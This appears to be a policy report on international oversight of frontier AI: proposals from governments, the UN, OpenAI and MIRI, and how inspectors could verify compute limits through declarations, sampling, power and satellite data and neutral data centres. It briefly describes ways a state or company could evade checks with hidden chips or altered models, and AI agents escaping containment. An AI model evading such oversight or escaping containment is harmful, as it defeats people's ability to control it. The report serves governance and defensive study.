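The institution would have three functions, of which the clearest is to set standards. The second, to "enable verification", is much vaguer. It could mean that the institution employs its own inspectors, accredits laboratories to test models, or only agrees on methods that states then use to check one another. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, which suggests it would have its own inspectors. But his comparison isn't in the text the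 other leaders signed, and that text doesn't mention a right to enter a site.

The third function is to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. For example, if the members had agreed on a threshold for hacking and a British evaluator found that an American model had crossed it, the institution would call a meeting. Governments might then warn their hospitals and banks, ask the developer to delay the release, or do nothing. This power is modest but could be useful, because a government that is obliged to attend has to form a view on the model.

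Before any meeting, however, somebody has to tell the institution about the model. The developer will usually know first, but the call doesn't specify who would have a duty to report. States would also have to agree on the thresholds and how to measure them. The American government has classified its threshold for hacking ability, so it would have to reveal that figure or help write a different one.

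The call does not create an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, sets no thresholds and starts no global testing regime. A government could honour its signature by commissioning a study and then deciding against the idea. To create an institution with inspectors, governments would have to negotiate and ratify a statute, agree on a budget and hire staff. The IAEA's statute took effect more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953.

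The list of signatories has grown since the launch, so any count needs a date:

- On 21 September, there were 22 leaders. President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives the number of countries as 20. Both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.
- On 22 September, there were 21 countries and the Commission, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
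- On 20 November, there were 32 states and the Commission, by the UN's count in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Most of the first signatories were heads of state or government, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories on 22 September. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

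The absence of the United States and China matters most because most frontier developers are based there. An institution made up only of the first signatories would have few frontier training runs to inspect, though the Emirates is building very large AI data centres that could host some. The signatories also include the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and the European Commission, which already enforces rules on foreign models sold in Europe. They could therefore influence American companies without the American government's signature, but probably not enough to get inspectors into data centres in the United States.

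### Bridgetown and the December plenary

The UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish-Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Guterres asked states at the summit to develop a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", a milder proposal than an international inspectorate. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he gave them a year to do it.

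The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so they can learn from one another. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety arrangements, Global Issues reported.

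The framework's "independent oversight" would therefore mostly have to come from national bodies, which many countries don't have. Gill cited a World Bank report that found 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. If agents broke into a bank in a country without such a team, the country might have nobody who could preserve the evidence, and a right to inspect the developer would be of little use to it.

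Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. It seeks about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts' closing declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get the framework finished by the November 2027 deadline Guterres set.

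Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Safety and Security to gain access to markets. The text is voluntary, though Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* notes that it includes a common framework for managing risk. Support has grown from six states, listed by the Canadian government on 9 November, to 17, counted by the UN on 20 November. If a large market such as the European Union made the principles a legal condition of sale, companies would have a strong reason to comply, and no new international body would be necessary. However, the EU would still be checking models and documents, not foreign data centres.

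The next UN meeting is the General Assembly's informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December. Biometric Update reports that it is meant to build political support before the Global Dialogue in May. An informal plenary can't set up an inspectorate. The Assembly could start negotiations on one through a formal resolution, but it can't compel a state to accept the resulting treaty.

### A treaty, a coalition or an American-led forum

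Supporters of an international body also disagree about who should belong to it and what legal form it should take.

Singapore favours a treaty open to every country. In a framework convention, states first accept broad duties and then negotiate the difficult details in later agreements called protocols. This approach worked quickly for the ozone layer, where states signed the Vienna Convention in 1985 and agreed two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, to cut specific chemicals. It has been much slower for climate change.

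Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister who made the proposal, acknowledged that countries don't trust one another over advanced technology. He would therefore start with comparable testing methods and cross-border reports of incidents. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, wants the General Assembly to pass a resolution opening negotiations. By 23 November, 58 legislators had signed its declaration. The negotiators would have to decide whether one country must accept another's evaluation of a model, and whether the convention's body could enforce anything itself.

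In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) prefer to start with a coalition. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both served on the UN advisory body. They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build regulators and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. They argue that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, so willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies could begin the work without a universal treaty.

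They name Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the countries that could build momentum. They think the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start. In their view, the main conflict is between governments and private companies, because every state is struggling with technology that companies develop with little public oversight.

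The argument is convincing for the agency's proposed tasks. A coalition without the two largest AI powers can compare tests, train regulators and publish its findings. It could also permanently house the existing network of public AI testing institutes, which has begun to develop shared methods. But most frontier companies are American or Chinese, and a coalition without their home governments can't give itself the right to inspect them.

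In May 2026 OpenAI supported an international body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. In a Financial Times article on 2 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a "simple framework" built around an American-led forum of governments and independent technical experts. Chesterman and Hall thought this better than leaving every country to improvise, but objected that Altman's article did not mention the UN. Countries outside the forum would have to accept rules they had no part in making.

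OpenAI's proposals have also changed. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Altman again said the world might need something like the IAEA. In June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

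The published accounts of the May, June and July proposals do not mention inspectors. The omission may be realistic for a forum that shares benchmarks, but it is a serious gap in a plan for a coordinated slowdown. A company that slowed down would want to know that its competitors had too, and someone would need the kind of access OpenAI proposed in 2023 to check.

### Registering escapes and certifying regulators

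In an open letter of 13 October, roughly 400 scientists proposed a body focused more narrowly on the containment of AI models with strong hacking skills. It would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to a Reuters report carried by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. It would respond to an escape or a break-in, which is usually easier to establish than whether a model has crossed a threshold of general ability.

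In a case like the one in Barbados, the registry could tell other developers which weakness the agents had used, so that they could check their own test environments. It would probably keep the details confidential until companies had fixed the weakness, because publishing them earlier would also help attackers. Its main limitation is that it depends entirely on reports. A developer might not notice an escape, or might hide it, and without inspectors the registry couldn't easily tell whether a company that reported nothing had been careful or had failed to report an escape. National law could help by penalising companies that fail to report.

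Another approach would leave each government to regulate its own companies and have an international body check the governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would set minimum standards for regulation and certify the countries that meet them. Member states could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Civil aviation has a similar system, in which a UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines and other countries can restrict flights from countries that do badly.

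Certification is less intrusive than inspection because foreigners would examine the regulator and its procedures, while the country's own officials examined the companies. A government afraid of losing secrets should therefore find it easier to accept. But the United States might fail the first audit, since it has no federal regulator with general power over frontier models. Certification is also poorly suited to catching a government that wants to cheat, because even an excellent regulator that supervised every private company in the country could have no access to a secret military project.

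### Policing a ban

Some campaigners want to prohibit superintelligence, at least until people know how to control it. A body that enforces such a ban would have to forbid the steps that lead to superintelligence, because it might be too late to stop the system once somebody has built it.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap as in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 proposal for a consortium. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be allowed but monitored. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

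Members would have to keep their AI chips in declared sites that the coalition could monitor, except for groups of up to 16 of the chips that were standard in 2023. The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites. A small firm or university department could reach the 16-chip limit, so monitoring would be a much larger job than watching a handful of frontier companies. MIRI concedes that better training methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

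Andrea Miotti, the co-author of the 2023 proposal, relied less on international institutions in a June 2026 article for the online magazine Persuasion. He now runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Under his plan, the United States would first prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement. Each member would make sure that nobody developed it on its territory, and together they would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against non-members that tried to. He wants members to "trust but verify", but names no international body to do the verifying. If each member policed itself, the others would have to rely on their intelligence services to find out whether it was cheating.

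Miotti argues that governments must hurry because better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. This is a good reason to start early if the ban is supposed to give safety research more time. But a permanent ban would become harder to police every year, even if every government remained committed to it. MIRI's draft is meant to slow this loss of oversight by restricting research as well as chips. Inspectors would then have to judge what researchers are working on, which is harder than counting hardware.

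Every proposal here that clearly includes a right to inspect also includes a threshold or a ban. This makes sense because inspectors need a rule to check compliance against, and governments that have not agreed on any limit have little reason to let foreigners into their data centres. The table sorts the proposals by the strongest power each one clearly includes. A dash marks a point that the proposal, or its published summary, leaves open.

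| Strongest power | Proposal | Legal form | Members | Trigger for action | Right to enter a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | UN scientific panel, August 2025 | General Assembly resolution | 40 individual experts | Regular reports and briefs | No |
| Set standards | Chesterman and Hall's agency, July 2026 | Coalition at first | Willing states, scientists, civil society, companies | — | None proposed |
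| Set standards | Guterres's framework, November 2026 | Voluntary framework | UN member states | — | No |
| Set standards and convene states | Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | Political statement; institution's form is open | UN member states | Model crosses a capability threshold | — |
| Set standards; verification planned | Singapore's convention, September 2026 | Treaty | UN member states | — | — |
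| Coordinate a slowdown | OpenAI's proposals, May to July 2026 | International body or forum | Leading governments, including China | When safety work needs time to catch up | None described |
| Register incidents | Scientists' letter, October 2026 | — | — | Significant security incident | None described |
| Certify regulators | Trager and colleagues, 2023 | International organisation | States | Audit of a country's regulation | No, it examines governments |
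| Inspect | OpenAI's authority, May 2023 | — | — | Project passes a capability or compute threshold | Yes, to inspect systems |
| Enforce a ban | Miotti and Wasil's consortium, October 2023 | International agreement | States | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | — |
| Enforce a ban | MIRI's draft, November 2025 | Treaty | Coalition led by the US and China | Excessive training, banned research or suspected hidden chips | Yes, including challenge inspections |
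| Enforce a ban | Miotti's article, June 2026 | International agreement without a named body | Willing states | Attempt to build superintelligence | — |

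## How inspectors would check compliance

Suppose a group of states has agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until outside evaluators have approved the plan. One member state has 100 data centres large enough to fall under the agreement. The biggest, Northfield, belongs to a private company and holds 100,000 AI chips. The agreement and the site are invented, but researchers have published fairly detailed plans for how inspectors could check a site like this.

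Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not yet gone through peer review, break the job into four claims that inspectors would have to establish:

- The chips at declared sites did the work the state says they did.
- That work complied with the rule.
- The declared sites did no other large-scale work.
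- No large undeclared sites or collections of chips exist.

If all four claims are true, a large breach is impossible. A state that wanted to cheat would do so on the claim that inspectors were worst at checking, so checking three claims well can't make up for checking the fourth poorly.

### The declaration

The state begins by listing its data centres, their owners, the number of chips of each type and what the chips are used for. For Northfield, it declares 100,000 chips, with one fifth used to train a model that will stay below the limit and the rest used to answer customers' requests.

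Baker and colleagues consider a list of sites and owners much less sensitive than information about how the chips are used. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Still, competitors would learn from the list how much computing power a company has, and an enemy could use it to target a military data centre. At this stage the inspectors know only what the state has chosen to tell them.

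### From chips to operations

To turn a list of chips into FLOP, inspectors multiply four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, which is often below half because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose Northfield used all its chips for the ninety-day run in the earlier examples, with 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run would use:

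100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP after about 29 days, so inspectors who came once a quarter could arrive two months after the breach. Utilisation is probably the hardest of the four numbers to check from outside. The run would take 39 days to reach the limit at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%. The run the state declared, on 20,000 chips, would use about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and stay within the rule.

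Even an accurate compute figure is a poor guide to what a model can do, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and Northfield could train it in three days. Training compute also excludes much of what developers do afterwards, such as giving a model tools or letting it work longer on each problem. Some very large computations, such as climate simulations, are harmless.

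A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's threshold stays fixed while the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold set at the frontier today would be one sixteenth of the compute used for frontier models in two years.

People who want to limit training compute disagree about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four name a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Northfield could reach the lowest in seven hours and the highest in nine and a half months. This thousandfold gap suggests that nobody can yet derive the number from evidence about danger. Compute is more useful for choosing which training runs to examine more closely, with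 the next step based on tests of the model's abilities.

### Comparing the declaration with other records

Before they travel, the inspectors compare the declaration with evidence from other sources. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) divides such checks into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about the hardware.

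Sales records are a good place to start because few companies make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It could trace another 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors also can't tell from a sales record which building a chip is in now. The records include customers and prices, which chipmakers would want the inspectorate to keep confidential.

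Electricity use gives a second estimate. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 of the chips that were standard in 2023 need about 10 megawatts, so Northfield should draw about 100. If the power company's records show 120, the extra 20 could come from undeclared chips or only from inefficient cooling. Ansari warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study has measured how often it would raise false alarms.

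The third comparison is with satellite images, which can be taken without the state's permission. According to Epoch AI, an AI data centre has large cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI combines images with building permits to estimate a site's size. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large American sites that held about 15% of the computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The database has kept growing, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published a report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder to repeat.

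These comparisons can show that a building is too big, gives off too much heat or uses too much power to match its declaration, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing.

### Choosing which sites to visit

An inspectorate with a limited budget can't visit every site each year. If it chooses sites at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

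Here *N* is the number of declared sites, *d* the number in breach and *n* the number visited. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose *n* sites from *N*. The fraction is the chance that every site visited is compliant.

If 5 of 100 sites are in breach and inspectors visit 20, they have about a 68% chance of finding at least one breach. To reach 95%, they would have to visit 45 sites. Both figures assume that a visit to a site in breach always reveals the breach. If it did so only half the time, 20 visits would give a chance of about 41%.

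Inspectors are less likely to find a breach when only one site is responsible. Twenty visits then give a 20% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires 95 visits. A site of Northfield's size could carry out a forbidden training run by itself, so it would make sense for inspectors to visit the largest sites every time and choose at random only among the others.

Earlier checks can also make visits more likely to find breaches. Suppose the sales, power and satellite records showed that 60 of the 100 sites were almost certainly keeping the rule, and that the five breaches were somewhere in the other 40. Inspectors who visited 20 of those 40 sites at random would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one breach.

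A single team of five inspectors could make 45 week-long visits a year, but qualified people may be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures would also need constant revision, because AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

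### Inside the data centre

At Northfield the inspectors count the chips, or a random sample of them, and compare the serial numbers with the declaration. They compare the building with its plans to check for undeclared rooms. They also read the power meters and check that nobody has tampered with any cameras or seals left during the previous visit.

An inspection visit exposes how the company arranges and cools its machines, which suppliers it uses and possibly the names of its customers. An escort can keep inspectors out of unrelated areas, and the agreement can limit what they may photograph or take away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises governments not to put AI chips alongside other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, because inspectors who are kept out of a building to protect that equipment can't count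 the chips inside.

A visit mainly establishes what equipment is at a site, because inspectors can't tell what a chip has computed by looking at it. They also need a record of what the chips did between visits, especially when a training run can break the rule within a month. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 33 arms control treaties and found that permanent international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. For AI, they propose continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and otherwise visit only after an unexplained reading or at a state's request.

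### Examining the work and the model

Inspectors would next need to find out what the chips did. Northfield's operator already records chip-hours, power and network traffic to bill its customers, and Ansari rates such records as usable now. Software can recognise AI training from measurements like these. In one study Ansari cites, it was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, but the operators were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to mislead it.

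Even a correct label of "training" doesn't reveal which model the company trained or for how long. One way to check is to repeat part of the work:

1. During training, the company regularly saves the state of its model and publishes a short code computed from each saved copy. The code doesn't reveal the copy, but changing the copy later would change the code.
2. Inspectors pick some stretches of the run at random.
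3. The company supplies the saved copies, data and software for those stretches, and a trusted computer confirms that they match the codes.
4. The trusted computer repeats the stretches and checks that the results are close to what the company declared.

Inspectors can use the same sampling formula for stretches of training as for sites, so they don't need to repeat the whole run. But Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better tests for results that a company has fabricated.

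Another method is to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing evidence of all this traffic where the data centre connects to the internet, so that inspectors would not have to trust each chip. Somebody must still analyse the raw evidence, and it covers only the chips the inspectors know about.

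Finally, evaluators test the model itself. This step exposes the developer's most valuable secrets, because a rival that stole a copy of the model would get most of what the developer paid for. The evaluators must also keep their test questions secret, since a company that knew them in advance could prepare the model for them. A pass shows only that the model met those particular tests, and Baker and colleagues treat whether a technical rule prevents harm as a separate, unsolved problem.

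### Queries and findings

The inspectors still have to explain Northfield's extra 20 megawatts. They ask the company, which blames an old cooling system. A separate meter confirms that the cooling system accounts for 15 of the 20 megawatts. The remaining 5 megawatts could run about 5,000 chips.

Whether this discrepancy matters depends on the compute limit. If 5,000 hidden chips had joined the 20,000 openly training a model, the run would have used about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, still under the limit. The inspectors could report that they found no breach and check the meters again next time. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft agreement, the 5,000 hidden chips alone could reach the limit in about six days, so the same discrepancy would be serious.

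Most discrepancies will probably have innocent causes. Suppose 5 of 100 sites are in breach, and a check flags 90% of those sites and 10% of the compliant ones. On average it will flag 14 sites, of which four or five are in breach. An inspectorate that accused a government after every flag would be wrong about two times in three.

For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful steps. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the specific problem, then demand more intrusive checks there. If that fails, they could demand that the site stop work temporarily, or the parties could impose a partial penalty.

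The inspectors then report that they found a breach, found none, or couldn't tell. Finding no breach doesn't prove there was none, so an honest report would include how many sites the inspectors visited and what they couldn't see. If they find a breach, they must work out whether the cloud company, its customer or the government was responsible. A duty to report breaches would help, because a company or government that knew and kept quiet would share the blame. Other states will want to see the evidence, but the full evidence may contain the company's secrets.

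### Sites that nobody declared

The sampling formula works only for declared sites. Suppose the state has a 101st data centre that it never declared, and the only breach is there. Then *d* is zero for the 100 declared sites, and inspectors have no chance of finding the breach even if they visit all 100. They would truthfully report that they found nothing wrong, which would wrongly suggest that the state was complying.

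Finding the 101st site depends on sales records, images, power data and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outside evidence works for sites of different sizes. The table combines their conclusions with the compute formula, assuming chips with the same speed and utilisation as Northfield's.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Can outsiders find it, if nobody is hiding it? |
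|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 9½ months | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | 79 years | Not from images |

The limit of around 10 megawatts comes largely from one test of software that recognises data centres in satellite pictures. The software found every site above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state deliberately hid a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could entirely rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They estimate that up to roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more tracing. That is enough for ten Northfields, but the chips may be scattered among many ordinary owners.

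An agreement with a high threshold is much easier to verify than one with a low threshold. A site that is hard to find would take years to exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but could exceed one of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. As algorithms improve, governments will want to lower the threshold, and each reduction will make undeclared sites a bigger problem.

Starting early would leave inspectors fewer chips to search for. If they followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking is feasible while so few factories can make the chips.

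Inspectors could also learn of a secret project from the people working on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini model, and these counts leave out many builders and suppliers. Anyone involved in a secret project of that size could report it, although a government could pick a smaller and more loyal team, and AI may reduce the number of people needed. A tip could lead to a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want some unexplained readings to trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally.

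### Borrowing the IAEA's tools

The IAEA has decades of practice at checking declarations. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) asked which of its methods would work for AI. She examined 24 tools that the agency uses to judge whether states are keeping nuclear technology civilian. She looked for an equivalent of each in model development and in computing hardware, and considered how complex it would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start. She took no position on whether there should be an "IAEA for AI".

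The agency's general method carries over well. It compares what states declare, what its inspectors collect and what it learns from elsewhere, so that an error in one source may show up in another. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

- **A database of public information** has high feasibility. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific articles, social media posts and other material, and analysts check the entries by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
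- **Voluntary reporting** has medium feasibility. States tell the IAEA about some trade and research that they aren't obliged to declare. AI developers already publish reports on their models and could add incidents or detailed test results, but they would decide what to include.
- **A full inventory** has low feasibility. Nuclear facilities must list all their nuclear material. AI companies could list their chips, memory, network equipment and cooling systems, but no international body has the power to make them do it.

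Inventories are rated low more because no inspectorate exists than because they are technically difficult. If states had already set one up, a list of chips would be one of the easier things for it to demand. Public databases, by contrast, are easy to start but contain little that a government wants to keep secret.

Tools that measure nuclear material are harder to transfer to AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and detect its radiation, and if some has gone missing, their measurements won't match the records. They could keep similar records of chips and, more roughly, of the computing the chips do, but not of models, because a company can copy a model and still have the original.

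### How ready the technology is

Baker and colleagues used existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six separate ways, or "layers", of checking large-scale AI work (thousands of chips running for months). Each layer could eventually support all four of their claims, so if one failed, the others might still catch a breach.

| Layer | What it would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What each chip ran | Some exist, but probably aren't secure enough |
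| Devices that read network traffic | Data passing between chips | Need development; the strongest need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any of the four claims | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Any of the four claims | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any of the four claims | Exists, but other states can't easily check it |

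The layers that are ready all depend on people, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable those layers are. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could defeat the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres but probably could after five years of serious effort, even under difficult conditions such as rapid improvements in algorithms and training spread across many small sites. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years, because armies do not want foreigners to examine their weapons' software.

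The two studies differ most over devices attached to the outside of chips or networks. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install these after as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues expect that precise checks could need a device for every chip, which means making and fitting millions of them. One device per rack of machines would be cheaper and less accurate. The shorter estimate may be right for a simple device at a few sites, but it seems too short for the whole industry. The studies share an author, Miles Brundage, so their points of agreement are not fully independent.

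Everyone expects changes to the chips themselves to take longer. Ansari assessed 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters inside chips to count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and early 2035. The few factories the plan depends on may no longer dominate production by then.

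Replacing existing chips sooner would be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has several times as many chips. Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about how difficult and expensive it would be to install their network-based system at scale, and how long it would take.

Research is much cheaper, but few people have funded it. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of verification hardware, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for related work. Unless governments have been spending a lot in secret, the five years of serious effort have probably not begun.

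### Trade secrets

Companies and governments object that an inspector who learns enough to verify a training run may learn enough to copy it. A Chinese official inspecting an American data centre, or an American inspecting a Chinese one, could be a spy. Even an honest inspector might later work for a competitor.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing these secrets. The main proposal, which he set out with colleagues in 2025, is a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. The company would send in its encrypted data, and the inspectorate would send in its secret tests. Computers there would check the data against codes the company had published during training, run the tests and release only the result. Neither side would see the other's material, and guards could stop anyone from taking it out of the building.

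Britain's AI Security Institute has already run a small pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips to hide the institute's tests from Anthropic and Anthropic's model from the institute. Both sides wanted the pilot to succeed, but a treaty would need equipment that could withstand a hostile intelligence service. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware.

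Keeping secrets also limits what inspectors can learn. If the neutral data centre reports only "pass" or "fail", nobody can investigate a strange result. Letting inspectors see more would help them understand the result but would also leak more information. Governments could start by letting inspectors examine old training runs, whose secrets are worth less, and then give them access to current ones if nothing leaked.

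### Chips in private hands

Private companies own most of the chips, so a state that agreed to inspections would also need a law giving inspectors access to the companies' data centres, and a company might challenge that law in court. There are also millions of powerful graphics chips in homes and small offices, and Harack and colleagues say the best of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. No free country would let foreign officials search private homes for them.

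The agreement could exempt small stocks of AI chips. Baker and colleagues would leave out anything smaller than thousands of high-end chips, and they suggest that a limit of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. Owners at that scale are mostly large companies, which already deal with tax, safety and environmental inspectors. Cloud providers could check the identity of large customers, as banks do.

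An exemption is reasonable while dangerous models require huge data centres. If developers learned to train such models on ordinary equipment, it would be harder to justify, and a government would have to choose between intrusive searches and accepting that some models would escape control. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences, and don't expect it to prevent any particular capability for ever.

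### Models already in use

Most of these checks concern training, but harm occurs when people or other programs use the models. A company could also alter a model after the evaluators had approved it.

Inspectors can partly check that customers are getting the approved model. They could compute a short code from the approved model and check that the copy serving customers produces the same one. They could also rerun a random sample of customers' requests through the approved model and compare its answers with those the customers received. Baker and colleagues warn that testing the public product isn't enough, because a company or an army may use another model privately. The sampling exposes customers' conversations, so it would have to happen somewhere like a neutral data centre.

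These checks work for models that run on thousands of chips in known places. A small group using a powerful model on a few machines would escape most of them, as would anyone running a model that its developer had released for download. Downloadable models would therefore need checking before release.

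## What nuclear and chemical inspection shows

Governments began letting foreign inspectors into nuclear plants in the late 1950s, and later into missile and chemical factories. These inspections are the best available evidence of what inspectors of AI could achieve, although none of the inspectors had to judge what software could do.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each country declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors then check the accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

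material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 510 kg left but has only 502 kg, so 8 kg is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats that amount of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, its threshold is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of material that can be used directly in a bomb within about a month.

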